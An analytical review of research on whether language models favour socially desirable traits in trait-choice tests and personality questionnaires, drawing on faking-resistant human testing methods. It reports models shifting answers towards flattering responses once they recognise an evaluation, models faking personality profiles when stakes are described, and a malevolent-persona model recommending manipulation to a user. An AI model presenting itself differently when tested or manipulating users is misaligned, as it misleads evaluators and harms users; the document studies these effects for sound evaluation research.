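GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the statements for Okada and colleagues and were also among the nine models that took the resulting test. All six models that Li and colleagues tested had also supplied ratings. Using the same models for both tasks is convenient, but a model's ratings may partly reflect its own dispositions. For example, training a model to be cautious may lead it both to behave carefully and to rate "careful" higher than people do.

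Suppose the model's rating of a trait is the true desirability, s, plus c times its disposition towards the trait, d. If the tester matches pairs on these ratings, the trait that the model is more disposed towards must have the lower true desirability, or the ratings would not be equal. The pull towards desirable words then works against the disposition:

log-odds of choosing i over j = (1 − b × c) × (dᵢ − dⱼ)

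With b at 0.6 and c at 0.5, a disposition that should produce a 73% preference produces only 67%. If b × c reaches 1, the preference disappears, and the tester would conclude that the model has no disposition.

Okada and colleagues guarded against this by asking about a general standard, averaging two models and checking the results against human ratings. These steps probably keep c small, but they don't show that it is zero. GPT-5 and Gemini agreed with each other (0.993, on statements) more closely than either agreed with people (0.95, on adjectives). The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the materials differ, but they suggest that the models share some departures from human judgement. Averaging the models would not remove those shared departures.

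Leaving the tested model out of the ratings only partly solves the problem, because other assistants have had similar training. Human ratings avoid the circularity, and the model's own ratings can then be compared with them. If a model rates "careful" two points higher than people do and also picks it more often than the human ratings predict, its choice reflects more than the word's general appeal. The model may have a careful disposition or only a high opinion of carefulness, and a tester would have to observe its behavior to find out which.

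## Do published trait-choice rankings follow desirability?

Two published studies rank the same 144 traits by how often language models choose them. If models mostly pick the trait whose name sounds more desirable, the rankings should run roughly from the most desirable name to the least. Neither study compared its rankings with desirability ratings, so the only available evidence is where particular traits rank and how closely different models agree.

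### Three small models before and after training

Before character training, the three models that Maiya and colleagues tested tended towards different traits. Qwen leaned towards "methodical" and "formal", Llama towards "colloquial", and Gemma towards "excitable", "enthusiastic" and "anxious". The Spearman correlation between their rankings averaged 0.44, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones.

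"Anxious" was Gemma's top trait when the prompt asked which one it would most like to adopt. Few people find anxiety attractive, so a bias towards flattering names can't explain this result. It may not show a real preference either. Gemma's top three traits all suggest agitation. If the model tends to write excitedly whichever trait it has chosen, the judge may have picked the trait that best fitted the tone.

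For each persona, Maiya and colleagues charted the five traits that rose most and the five that fell most. In Llama, training towards the loving and flourishing personas raised broadly positive traits and lowered negative ones such as arrogance. Lambert says "gentle" and "harmonious" gained most under the loving persona. Training towards the malevolent persona, which Maiya and colleagues call "misalignment", made Llama more likely to choose "argumentative" and less likely to choose "remorseful". Lambert also reports that a "depressing" persona promoted "demanding" or "blunt". None of the 11 personas has that name, so he probably means the malevolent one.

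The reversal shows that developers' training can affect whether a model chooses traits with flattering names, although a change in how strongly the model favors such names could also have caused the reversal.

The training texts suggest another reason for some of these shifts. Maiya and colleagues wrote a "constitution" for each persona, a list of about ten first-person statements. The loving one describes its tone as "calm, patient, and supportive", and all three words are on the list of 144 traits. After learning from example answers, each model also trained on 12,000 texts that it had written in character, including 10,000 reflections on itself, such as a Wikipedia-style biography. A model may choose "gentle" because it trained on texts in which it often called itself gentle. This could happen even if the model has no general preference for flattering words and its behaviour has not changed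 much.

The malevolent constitution instructs the model to avoid open hostility and to appear "calm, rational". Both words are on the trait list, but "argumentative" was one of the traits that rose. Training may have made unflattering names more attractive in general, or "argumentative" may simply have been a fair description, since the model's behaviour was less covert than the constitution required. In informal tests, Maiya and colleagues found that the fully trained model manipulated users less subtly than it had after the first stage of training. In one sample answer, it openly recommended "strategic manipulation techniques" to a user who was arguing with a partner.

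Training all three models towards the loving persona widened the spread of their scores and raised the average correlation between their rankings from 0.44 to 0.87. If their scores shared only desirability, and their dispositions still differed as much as before, the pull b would have to nearly triple to produce this rise, which would roughly double the range of the scores.

Desirability may explain the convergence, but the models also had other reasons to converge. They learned from the same constitution and from example answers by the same teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, which was also the judge. Repeating the calculation for the poetic persona, whose traits are not especially flattering, would help to separate these explanations. If the three rankings converged just as much for that persona, shared training would be enough to explain the convergence.

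### What the three instructions can show

Maiya and colleagues published nine charts, one for each combination of model and instruction (preference, self-description or random choice), but reported no statistic for how closely the rankings agreed between instructions.

The charts show changes after training, but the five largest rises could be due to chance. With 25,000 judgments per ranking, a model that chose at random both times would still show rises of roughly 50 to 70 Elo points among its top five traits. Only larger changes under "choose randomly" would be good evidence that training altered the choices the model makes without being asked for a preference.

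The scores from before training would be more informative about desirability. If models favour desirable traits out of self-flattery, the preference should be strongest when the prompt asks which trait feels most like the model, and much weaker when it asks for a random choice. If the preference comes from word associations, it could remain even when the prompt asks for a random choice, especially as language models are bad at choosing randomly. A judge that favours nicer traits would affect all three rankings. Strong agreement between the rankings would therefore make self-flattery less likely, but it would not show that the models were expressing their dispositions.

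### Nine newer models

Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026), in *Same Voice, Different Lab*, applied the method to nine models available in early 2026, including GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They used the same trait list and judge, and ran 10,256 trials per model, so each pair of traits came up about once on average and each trait appeared in about 142 trials. They don't say which of the three instructions they used.

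Correlations between pairs of the nine rankings averaged 0.763, ranging from 0.636 for Qwen3 and Trinity-Mini to 0.906 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1's ranking was closer to that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a rival company's model, than to that of OpenAI's older GPT-4o (0.831).

All nine models placed "foolish" and "sycophantic" in their bottom 15, as we would expect if models favoured flattering names. But competent assistants are rarely foolish, so the low rank for "foolish" may simply be accurate. "Sycophantic" is a better test because chatbots do flatter people. Krishna and colleagues cite OpenAI's evaluations, in which the rate of sycophantic responses fell from 14.5% to under 6% with GPT-5. A model that still flatters users occasionally may avoid the word because it is an insult, though a rate below 6% could also justify a low rank.

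Krishna and colleagues found that the models agreed most about the traits at the top and bottom of the list and least about those in the middle. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of a trait's rank across the nine models. At first sight this fits the desirability reading well, because the models would all rank clear compliments high and clear insults low, and differ over the rest.

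However, much of this pattern comes from using ranks. A trait at the top has no room to move up, and scores in the middle lie close together, so a small change in score can move a trait there past many others. The last column of the table shows roughly what would happen if the models disagreed equally about every trait. It assumes that the scores follow a bell curve and the average correlation is the observed 0.763.

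| Place by average rank | Example traits | Observed standard deviation | Expected with equal disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | structured, systematic, precise | 9.2 | about 11 |
| 21–50 | technical, elaborate, confident | 18.5 | about 20 |
| 51–100 | reflective, decisive, verbose | 22.5 | about 22 |
| 100–144 | excitable, passionate, competitive | 15.7 | about 15 |

The two columns are close, although the models agree slightly more about the top 20 traits than this calculation predicts. The models' greater disagreement about traits in the middle is therefore weak evidence for any theory of how they choose. Krishna and colleagues also suggest that the models agree more about the top traits than the bottom ones because training is better at amplifying traits than suppressing them, as earlier studies found. But their top group has 20 traits and their bottom group about 45, so the bottom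 group extends further into the middle of the list. That difference accounts for more than half of the gap in agreement between the two groups.

If models are drawn to desirable words, they should disagree most about traits with similar desirability ratings, wherever those traits rank. In the middle group, models disagreed most about "poetic", "contemplative", "simplistic" and "playful". These four don't look equally desirable, because "simplistic" is a criticism and "playful" is usually a compliment.

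### The compliments that lose

The top of the list is harder to explain by general desirability. Six of the nine models ranked "structured" first, and the other three ranked it second, sixth and ninth. "Systematic" and "methodical" were also near the top. These words are complimentary, but the same list includes warmer ones, such as "loving", which people rate as one of the most pleasant trait words. In the ratings that Okada and colleagues collected from language models, "Respect others" scored higher than "Do things according to a plan", so a ranking that followed those ratings would put "respectful" above "methodical".

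"Verbose" ranked somewhere from 51 to 100, above "passionate", which fell in the bottom group. Most people would probably rather be called passionate than verbose, but "verbose" describes many chatbots fairly accurately. Its rank does not reflect its desirability, whether the models chose the word or the judge applied it to long answers.

Krishna and colleagues also compared two groups of traits. The "Assistant" group includes "technical", "concrete" and "factual". The "Creative" group includes compliments such as "imaginative", "innovative" and "humorous", and a few less flattering names such as "sarcastic". Every model scored the Assistant group higher. GPT-5.1 gave the Creative traits an average Elo score of 757, compared with a neutral score of 1,000. A trait with that score would lose to an average trait about 80% of the time.

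The models with the widest spread of scores also tended to rate the Creative traits lowest. If a stronger preference for desirable words caused the wider spread, compliments such as "imaginative" should have scored higher in those models. A preference for assistant-like traits explains the result better.

The differences between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 are also hard to explain by desirability alone. Krishna and colleagues think it highly likely that the two models share a pretrained base, so these differences should come mostly from later training. "Patient" rose from 79th to 17th and "conservative" rose by 61 places. "Enthusiastic" fell by 47 places, "idealistic" by 62 and "poetic" by 95, from 29th to 124th. "Patient" and "enthusiastic" are both compliments, so a change in the preference for compliments would not move them so far in opposite directions.

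These results are evidence against a bias towards traits that people admire in one another, but not against a bias towards traits that people want in an assistant. "Structured" and "methodical" would probably earn high ratings as traits for an assistant, and "passionate" and "poetic" much lower ones. Structured, methodical answers also suit the practical questions that many users ask. A judge looking at a list of numbered steps has good reason to call it structured, even if the model ignored the two traits it was offered.

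The judge is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. GLM 4.5 Air also judged the three small models, and their rankings before training correlated at only 0.44, with "anxious" at the top of one of them. If the judge's bias towards certain traits determined the rankings, they should have correlated more strongly.

### The regression that nobody has published

The direct test is to regress one model's 144 trait scores on independent desirability ratings, which means fitting the line that best predicts a trait's score from its rating. As of October 2026, no published study seems to have done this for trait choices.

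The closest work deals with related tests. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) collected separate ratings of questionnaire items for valence and social desirability. Its instructions explain that a private struggle can be unpleasant to experience and still attract sympathy. This distinction would be useful for "anxious" and "remorseful", which a model might avoid as unpleasant or accept as signs of humility. *Side Effects of Character Training* used the training method from Maiya and colleagues, then scored models against all 11 constitutions. The scores are based on the constitutions' full statements, so they could help show whether the same changes appear in a test that doesn't use single trait names.

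Much of the material for the regression already exists. Krishna and colleagues published their code and all 102,560 responses, including the GPT-4o run. The main missing piece is a desirability rating for each trait. Human lists probably lack some of the odder names, such as "satisficing", but language models could rate those. If their ratings track human ones as closely as Okada and colleagues found, the errors would reduce a correlation across the whole list by only about 5%.

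If desirability is the only thing the nine published rankings share, it should correlate with a typical model's ranking at about 0.87, the square root of 0.763. For the small models, the expected correlations are 0.66 before training towards the loving persona and 0.93 after. Much lower correlations would mean that the rankings have something else in common. With 144 traits, a tester would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation as small as 0.23.

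A high correlation would be harder to interpret, because the slope of the line combines the model's tendency to choose desirable words with any real tendency towards desirable traits, which developers try to train in. A steep slope could come from either, but a shallow one would be good evidence that the tendency to choose desirable words is small.

The tester should run the regression twice, first with desirability ratings for an adult and then with ratings for an AI assistant. If models' choices follow what people want from assistants, the second set of ratings should predict the result for "structured" much better. The regression should also include word frequency, how well each trait suits the users' requests, and the judge's bias toward particular traits.

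A second regression would use the change in each trait's score after training. Traits mentioned in a persona's constitution need separate treatment, because training teaches those words directly. The loving constitution doesn't mention being logical or innovative. If the scores for "logical" and "innovative" still rose after loving training, and those for other unmentioned traits rose or fell in line with their desirability ratings, that would suggest training had strengthened a general preference for complimentary words. If only the scores for "gentle", "patient" and their near-synonyms rose, the training probably changed something more specific to the persona.

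## Do language models shift questionnaire answers towards desirable traits?

The effect of desirability on questionnaire answers is better studied than its effect on trait choices. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind for *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*. They used a 100-item questionnaire on the Big Five, the five broad traits that psychologists most often use to describe personality. The models answered each item with a number from 1 to 5. Each prompt held between 1 and 20 items, and every batch started a new conversation, so a model never saw its answers to earlier batches. GPT-4's average scores changed as follows:

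| Trait | High scorers tend to be | One item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | curious, imaginative | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.4 |
| Conscientiousness | organised, hard-working | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.4 |
| Extraversion | sociable, talkative | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.9 |
| Agreeableness | kind, cooperative | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.2 |
| Neuroticism | anxious, easily upset | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.1 |

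People generally prefer low neuroticism and high scores on the other four Big Five traits, and GPT-4 moved in the preferred direction on all five. Only the number of questions per batch changed, so the shift can't reflect a difference in GPT-4's dispositions.

Salecha and colleagues think the models could tell they were being evaluated. After five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 also changed their answers less than GPT-4 and Llama 3 did. Going from 1 item to 10 shifted GPT-4's answers by 1.06 human standard deviations and Llama 3's by 0.98, but GPT-3.5's by only 0.48 and PaLM 2's by 0.36. Claude 3 fits this pattern less well, because its larger version, Opus, shifted by 0.62 and its smaller version, Haiku, by only 0.29. A model can therefore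 probably recognise a personality test without changing its answers much.

A larger batch could also change the answers because the model writes them one after another. Once it has described itself as patient and tidy, it may keep giving flattering answers to stay consistent. Another experiment helps to separate the two explanations. When the prompt announced a Big Five survey and contained a single item, GPT-4's answers still moved in the desirable direction, about as far as they did with five items and no announcement. Consistency can't explain that shift, because there were no earlier answers in the conversation.

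These results don't show whether the single-item scores or the others describe GPT-4 more accurately. The single-item averages are typically only about a quarter of a point from 3, the middle of the scale, and GPT-4 may have chosen the middle because its training discouraged it from claiming any personality. In that case, 4.20 for conscientiousness could describe its work better than 3.25 does.

Models also do not score high on every trait that people admire. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gave GPT-5 a different Big Five questionnaire 20 times. Its conscientiousness was about 1.6 human standard deviations above the human average, and its neuroticism was about 1.1 below. But its extraversion, at 3.10, was close to the human average of 3.18, while the older GPT-3.5 scored 3.78. Like Han and colleagues' result for extraversion, this is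 evidence against a uniform shift towards desirable traits.

### Desirability or a habit of agreeing?

A respondent that tends to agree with statements whatever they say, which psychologists call acquiescence, can seem to be flattering itself if most of the statements are flattering. Psychologists guard against this with reverse-keyed items, where agreeing lowers the trait score. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is an ordinary item and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed.

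Salecha and colleagues tested GPT-4 with two versions of the questionnaire, one with only ordinary items and one with only reverse-keyed items. The larger batches moved its scores by an average of 0.76 points in the first version and 0.37 in the second. If acquiescence increases the shift in one version and reduces it by the same amount in the other, the part due to desirability is the average of the two, about 0.57 points, or about three-quarters of the shift in the ordinary version. The estimate is rough because the reversed items contained negations, which language models handle unreliably.

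Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) reported results in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* that at first seem to conflict with this. They gave 56 models a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, one item per conversation, and compared each model's answers to ordinary and reverse-keyed items. Suppose a model answers 4 out of 5 to both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". The second item is reverse-keyed, so its 4 counts as a 2, and the two answers average to a middling neuroticism score of 3. Because both answers were one point above the middle of the scale, the model is also counted as biased towards high numbers. Biases towards one end of the scale accounted for 81–90% of the differences among the models, compared with 9–16% among nearly 21,000 people.

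Meyer and colleagues argue that social desirability doesn't explain this bias. A model that favoured desirable answers would agree with "I keep my cool" and disagree with "I worry about things", and their analysis would count that pattern as a trait. Desirability and real traits together can therefore explain only the remaining 10–19% of the differences between models.

However, these percentages describe differences between models, so they would not reflect a pull towards desirable answers that affected every model equally. The researchers also presented one item at a time, the condition in which GPT-4's answers were closest to the middle of the scale. The two studies are therefore compatible, because desirability can move one model's answers a long way when it recognises a test, even if other habits explain most of the differences between models.

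### When looking good or bad would pay

In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) told models that something depended on their answers, which Salecha and colleagues had not done. They used the "Dark Triad", three traits that most people condemn: Machiavellianism (calculated manipulation), narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement) and psychopathy (impulsiveness and a lack of empathy). They tested seven models: DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4.1, Gemma 3 27B, Grok 4.3, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen 2.5 72B.

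The models chose one of four responses to a described situation instead of rating statements. Two of the responses expressed the trait and two did not. A model's score was the percentage of about 1,000 situations in which it chose a response that expressed the trait. The baseline prompt included a promise that the answers were private and that nobody would judge them. Four other prompts each described a setting in which a certain personality would be an advantage, without telling the model how to respond.

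| Prompt | Setting | Typical change from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Fake good, job | Applying to work at a psychological treatment centre | Machiavellianism and narcissism fell in most models, and psychopathy fell in all seven |
| Fake good, court | A court assesses readiness to return to society | Smaller falls, and psychopathy rose in DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemma 3 |
| Fake bad, job | Applying for a senior post that involves decisions that hurt employees | Machiavellianism and narcissism rose in most models |
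| Fake bad, court | A court decides between punishment and clinical treatment | Mixed |

The researchers measured the size of these effects in two ways. One was the change in the score, in percentage points. The other compared the situations in which a model switched to a response that expressed the trait with those in which it switched away from one. Their formula simplifies to

Q = (switches towards the trait − switches away from it) / (all switches + 1)

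Q runs from −1 to +1 and measures how one-sided the switches were, but not how common. If a model switched away from a trait in 9 of 1,000 situations and never towards it, Q would be −0.9, even though the score had fallen by less than one percentage point. This matters most for psychopathy, because several models scored close to zero at baseline and had little room to fall.

The changes were much larger when the prompt stated the aim outright. Told to project "a ruthless strategic profile" for the senior post, most models raised their Machiavellianism and narcissism scores by more than 70 percentage points. They could therefore give callous answers despite their low baseline scores. But the instruction comes close to a definition of Machiavellianism, so the rise mainly shows that the models follow instructions. GPT-4.1 gave no usable answer in 37–61% of cases, particularly when the prompt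 told it to feign mental impairment in court. Its remaining answers showed some of the largest increases.

"Fake bad" is a misleading name for the job prompts. An applicant for a job that involves hurting employees impresses the employer by seeming ruthless, so the rise in Machiavellianism is also a shift towards what the audience wants. The effect may be weaker in court because a defendant who hopes for treatment instead of prison gains by seeming ill, and manipulating people isn't much of a sign of illness.

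If models adapt to the audience in this way, a trait's desirability rating will predict their answers only when the raters and the audience have similar standards. In a trait-choice test, for example, a system prompt for a debt-collection assistant could make "demanding" more attractive than "gentle".

The experiment had no prompt with an equally detailed setting and nothing at stake, so some of the change may come from the subject matter. Mentioning a treatment centre might prompt caring answers even if nobody were applying for a job there. *GenPT* (2026) asked models more directly to show their best selves in a job interview. The models' questionnaire answers shifted towards the healthy side, most clearly on items about suicidal thoughts.

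### What 45 questionnaires have in common

If desirability affects questionnaires in general, a model that gives flattering answers on one should give them on others too. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues looked for shared patterns like this in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*. They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires, one item at a time, and reduced each questionnaire to a single score per model. They then used principal component analysis to find the single scale that best captured the differences between models. This scale accounted for 47.1% of the variation in the questionnaire scores. Models ranged from −10.3 (GPT-5.4-Pro) to 8.1 (Cohere's Command R7B) on it.

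To find out what the scale measured, the researchers had three psychology students rate 300 of the items on six properties without seeing the models' answers. The properties included social desirability, valence (pleasantness) and inner-life content (how much the item concerns feelings and experiences). The researchers then tested whether the ratings predicted which items followed the shared scale, meaning that models further along it gave higher answers. For the 289 items they could match, the six ratings together explained 22.1% of the variation between items.

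This 22.1% describes differences between items, so it is not a share of the 47.1%, which describes differences between models. Plisiecki and colleagues do not report how much of the shared variation between models comes from desirability. On its own, an item's desirability rating correlates at −0.385 with how closely the item follows the scale, which corresponds to about 15% of the variation between items. Desirability is therefore part of the shared scale, but most of what makes an item follow the scale is still unexplained.

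The true link may be somewhat stronger. Seven of the ten items with the most negative correlations come from the BIS/BAS Scales, a questionnaire about reactions to threats and rewards that normally uses 1 for "very true for me" and 4 for "very false for me". If the researchers kept that order, a high number on "I often act on the spur of the moment" means disagreement. Reversing those answers would probably bring the results closer to the desirability ratings.

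With all six ratings in one regression, social desirability had the largest coefficient (−0.41), followed by inner-life content (+0.23). Models near the GPT-5.4-Pro end of the scale tended to agree more with desirable items and less with items about inner experience. Valence, or how pleasant the described condition would be, correlated at −0.316 by itself, but its coefficient in the regression was only 0.03. This suggests that the answers depend more on how an item makes the respondent look than on its valence. A tester could hardly repeat this comparison with single trait names, because people rate the social desirability and valence of trait words almost identically.

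Names such as "anxious" and "excitable" also describe feelings, which gives a model another reason to reject them. It may disagree with "When I'm upset, my emotions feel overwhelming" because the statement is unflattering, or because its developers trained it not to claim emotions. Asking the models to answer as a typical human reduced the variance between their answers by about 61%. The items on which they disagreed less under this instruction also ranked the models almost the same way as the shared scale (correlation 0.86). A low rank for "anxious" in a trait-choice test could therefore come from a reluctance to claim feelings, even if the model doesn't prefer flattering words.

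### The self, the ideal self and the ideal assistant

If a model always gave the most desirable answer, its description of itself would already match its description of an ideal self. *Investigating gaps between LLM psychology and desired psychology*, a work in progress published online, compared the two for Qwen 3 32B and Gemma 3 27B. The author started from HEXACO, a questionnaire that resembles the Big Five but adds a trait called honesty-humility, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash expand it from 200 statements to 5,000. Half of the new statements for each characteristic were reverse-keyed. The models rated them under three instructions:

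- **As itself:** the model should answer honestly.
- **As its ideal future self:** the prompt said that the answers would be used to train the model, so it should answer as it would want its future self to.
- **As the ideal assistant:** the prompt said that the answers would be used to train another model.

Qwen described its ideal self very differently from its current self. Gemma's two descriptions were much closer, although both models gave the ideal self higher scores on every broad trait. The two models gave similar descriptions of the ideal assistant, but each model's ideal self differed from that assistant. For example, Qwen rated its ideal self as more anxious than its current self, but rated the ideal assistant closer to neutral on anxiety.

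These gaps suggest that desirability alone doesn't explain Qwen's answers. Its honest answers left plenty of room for improvement, so it can't have been choosing the most desirable answer every time. Few people would recommend more anxiety to an adult or an assistant, so neither standard explains that part of Qwen's ideal. A weaker bias towards desirable answers could still have affected all three sets. People also score lower when told to answer honestly than when they try to impress, and their honest answers may still be somewhat flattering.

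The wording of the instructions could also have produced part of the gap. A prompt that mentions an ideal future self implies that something should change, and Qwen may have changed its answers for that reason. Gemma's small gap is just as ambiguous, because its honest answers may already have been idealised. The author calls the results tentative and says the generated statements need more checking. An early batch included items such as "I love watching sunsets", which a text-only model can't truthfully agree with.

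The author also trained each model to give its ideal answers when asked to describe itself. On statements that were not in the training data, Qwen's self-description moved much of the way towards its ideal, while Gemma's moved inconsistently. Qwen's change disappeared when it reasoned before answering.

The preference and self-description instructions in Maiya and colleagues' trait-choice test draw a similar distinction. If the results for Qwen and Gemma also hold for the smaller Qwen and Gemma models in that test, the rankings from the two instructions should differ more for Qwen. One sign that they may not hold is that "anxious" was the small Gemma's top choice when it was asked what it would most like to adopt, but here it was Qwen, not Gemma, whose ideal self was more anxious.

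### From questionnaire answers to trait choices

A large shift on a questionnaire doesn't imply an equally large effect on trait choices. Suppose recognising a test makes a model rate itself one point higher on both "patient" and "organised". Its choice between the two may not change, because both became more attractive by the same amount, but its choice between "patient" and "arrogant" could change a great deal. This is why Okada and colleagues found large shifts on a Likert questionnaire but much smaller ones when the options were matched on desirability.

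A tester also can't convert a shift in rating points into b, the strength of the pull in the choice formula. The rating scale stops at 5, so a stronger pull can't raise the ratings of a model that already gives itself the top rating. The formula also depends on how consistently a model chooses between two traits, which separate ratings don't measure.

When a model chooses between two names, the closest equivalent to the bias towards high or low numbers that Meyer and colleagues found is a lean towards the first or second option. Shuffling the order stops this lean from favouring any trait, but the lean still makes the pull towards desirable traits look weaker than it is. Suppose a model picks whichever option comes first in 60% of trials, and in the rest picks "honest" over "manipulative" 98% of the time. Overall, it picks "honest" in 69% of trials, and a tester who ignored the lean would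 estimate b at about 0.12 instead of 0.6. The tester can detect the lean by running each pair in both orders and counting how often the choice changes.

Questionnaires are also weak evidence of how language models behave, even when written for them. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) asked models about habits such as refusing too often. The models' self-descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of their behaviour.

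The questionnaire studies are more useful as a source of ideas for experiments. For example, a tester could present the same pairs of traits with and without a sentence announcing a personality test. A similar announcement shifted GPT-4's answer to a single item. If the announcement makes the model's choices follow desirability ratings more closely, recognising a test can strengthen the pull towards desirable traits. If it makes no difference, either recognition has little effect on trait choices or the model had already recognised the test without the announcement.

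## How do faking-resistant formats work in human personality testing?

Job applicants have a reason to give flattering answers, so psychologists have spent decades trying to make personality tests harder to fake. One of the best-known attempts is the 1954 Edwards Personal Preference Schedule. Edwards had earlier linked a trait's desirability to how many students claimed it.

### Edwards's pairs

The schedule measures 15 needs, including achievement, order and autonomy, which Edwards took from a list by the psychologist Henry Murray. Respondents see two statements at a time and choose the one that describes them better. The schedule pairs statements for each need with statements for every other need twice, which makes 210 pairs. It repeats 15 of these pairs to check whether respondents answer consistently.

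Edwards first collected desirability ratings for the statements, then paired statements with roughly equal ratings. A pair might look like this:

- A. "I like to do new and different things."
- B. "I like to plan my work before I start it."

Statement A comes from the schedule and appears in the Science Museum Group's catalogue entry *Edwards Personal Preference Schedule (revised)*. Statement B is invented for illustration. Both sound fairly good, so an applicant who wants to impress gains little by choosing one over the other. The choice should depend more on whether the applicant prefers novelty or order.

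The schedule also has less flattering statements, such as one about feeling timid around superiors, which must be paired with equally unflattering ones. An applicant could deny both weaknesses in a pair on a Likert questionnaire, but here they must admit to one.

Matching brings the difference in desirability, sᵢ − sⱼ, close to zero in the formula for trait choices. The pull towards desirable words, b, then has almost no effect on the choice, so the tester doesn't need to know how strong it is.

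Rosenberg (1962) reports in *Self-Deception* that Edwards believed desirability accounted for only 16% of the variance in the schedule's scores. She also cites studies from 1958 and 1961 in which people faked the schedule under special instructions. Desirability still had an important influence on three needs: deference, succorance (seeking support) and abasement (accepting blame). Even so, the researchers concluded that the schedule was not very easy to fake.

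It is less clear that the schedule measured the needs it was supposed to. Rosenberg thought it did, citing studies such as one in which overachieving students scored higher on achievement and order. Stricker (1963) reviewed a decade of research in *A Review of the Edwards Personal Preference Schedule*. He agreed that the schedule had reduced the influence of desirability, but found little reason to assume that its scales measured the intended needs. The schedule had a poor record of prediction, and the main exception was the link between its achievement scale and academic achievement. Removing the influence of desirability therefore doesn't guarantee that a person's choices reveal their dispositions.

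### Differences that appear side by side

*A further look at social desirability* argues that Edwards's strategy of matching options on social desirability fails because people can better tell which of two options is more desirable when they see them together. It cites a 1960 study by Feldman and Corah as evidence.

Rating statements one at a time can easily miss such a difference. Suppose people rate "I keep my promises" and "I tell the truth" separately on a scale from 1 to 9. Each rater has to compare each statement with a vague idea of what an 8 means, and may give both an 8 while thinking slightly better of one. That idea may also change between the two ratings. Neither problem arises when the statements appear together, because the rater only has to decide which sounds better.

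A small difference in desirability can strongly affect the choices of someone determined to fake. If b is 0.6, a gap of 0.2 rating points raises the chance of choosing the more desirable statement from 50% to only 53%. But an applicant who cares only about making a good impression has a much larger b. If b is 10, the same gap raises the chance to 88%.

A tester can check for these differences by showing each pair to a new group of raters and asking which statement sounds better. If 80% of them choose the same one, the pair isn't well matched, even if the statements had the same average rating.

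### What three meta-analyses found

Researchers usually report the effect of faking in standard deviations. An effect of 0.5 would move an average respondent from the 50th percentile to about the 69th.

In *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?*, Cao and Drasgow (2019) combined studies that compared forced-choice scores under low stakes with scores under high stakes, real or imagined. Scores were only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall under high stakes. In hiring situations, scores on most traits rose much less than they do when people rate statements one at a time. Tests resisted faking better when the statements offered together were about equally desirable.

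The average of 0.06 may make these tests look more resistant than they are. If applicants raise their conscientiousness score by half a standard deviation and lower their openness score by the same amount, the average change is zero, but both scores are wrong. The average also combines real applicants with people pretending to be applicants.

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories*, Martínez and Salgado (2021) separated experiments from real selection and gave two estimates for each. The estimates were 0.46 and 0.12 in experiments, and −0.14 and −0.25 in real selection. Martínez and Salgado suggest that faking may be partly a laboratory phenomenon.

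Real applicants may fake less than people told to fake, because they fear getting caught or think their honest answers are good enough. The negative estimates don't necessarily mean that applicants undersell themselves, because studies of real selection often compare applicants with people who already have the job, and the two groups may differ in personality.

Even an experiment can overstate faking, because people's answers vary from one occasion to the next. In *Quasi-ipsative Forced-Choice Personality Inventories and the Control of Faking*, Martínez, Salgado and Lado (2022) measured an average effect of 0.21 on the Big Five traits. They attributed 0.12 of it to this variation and the remaining 0.09 to faking.

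An average shift in scores also doesn't show whether faking changes who gets the job. If every applicant gains half a standard deviation, the employer will still hire the same people. Faking does more harm when some applicants do it much more than others, because the scores then predict job performance less accurately. Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues (2023) therefore examined both problems in *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field*. As Stehlík (2024) explains in *Fighting with faking in personality assessments*, they compared forced choice with separately rated statements on how far average scores shifted and how much predictive accuracy each format lost.

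Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mix-Keying or Desirability-Matching in the Construction of Forced-Choice Measures?*, cite that meta-analysis as evidence that forced-choice scores predict important work outcomes better. They cite both it and Cao and Drasgow's meta-analysis for the claim that forced choice is substantially harder to fake if the statements are matched on desirability.

Someone testing a language model has more reason than an employer to worry about a uniform shift in scores. An employer mainly needs to know which applicant is the most conscientious, but the tester may want to know whether a particular model is honest. If every model looks more honest than it is, the tester could rank the models correctly and still wrongly conclude that this one is honest.

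### When the job decides what is desirable

Matching statements on general desirability can fail to prevent faking when people are trying to impress a particular employer. "I stay calm when others panic" and "I check every figure twice" may be equally desirable in an adult. But someone applying to be a paramedic will probably see the first as the better answer, and someone applying to be an accountant will probably see the second as better.

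Cao and Drasgow found that scores on forced-choice tests rose more for traits that were highly relevant to the job than for less relevant ones.

For a test aimed at a specific job, Li, Zhang and colleagues recommend asking raters how desirable each statement would be for that job. For a test used across many jobs, they recommend general desirability ratings. They also suggest using at least 30 raters and favouring statements on which most of them agree. Desirability ratings can differ between groups, as Diers found with Edwards's pairs, which matched for Canadian students but not for Hungarian ones.

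In one experiment, participants named their dream job and the organisation they wanted to work for, then answered a personality test as if applying there. Across the forced-choice versions of the test, conscientiousness was the easiest trait to fake and openness the hardest. This makes sense if nearly every employer wants conscientious staff but only some care about openness.

A job-specific test therefore has to be matched again for each kind of job, and a trait-choice test might also need to be matched again for each role a system prompt gives a language model.

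### Why some pairs need an unflattering statement

Pairs of equally flattering statements have another drawback. They can show that someone is more hard-working than friendly, but not whether the person is either.

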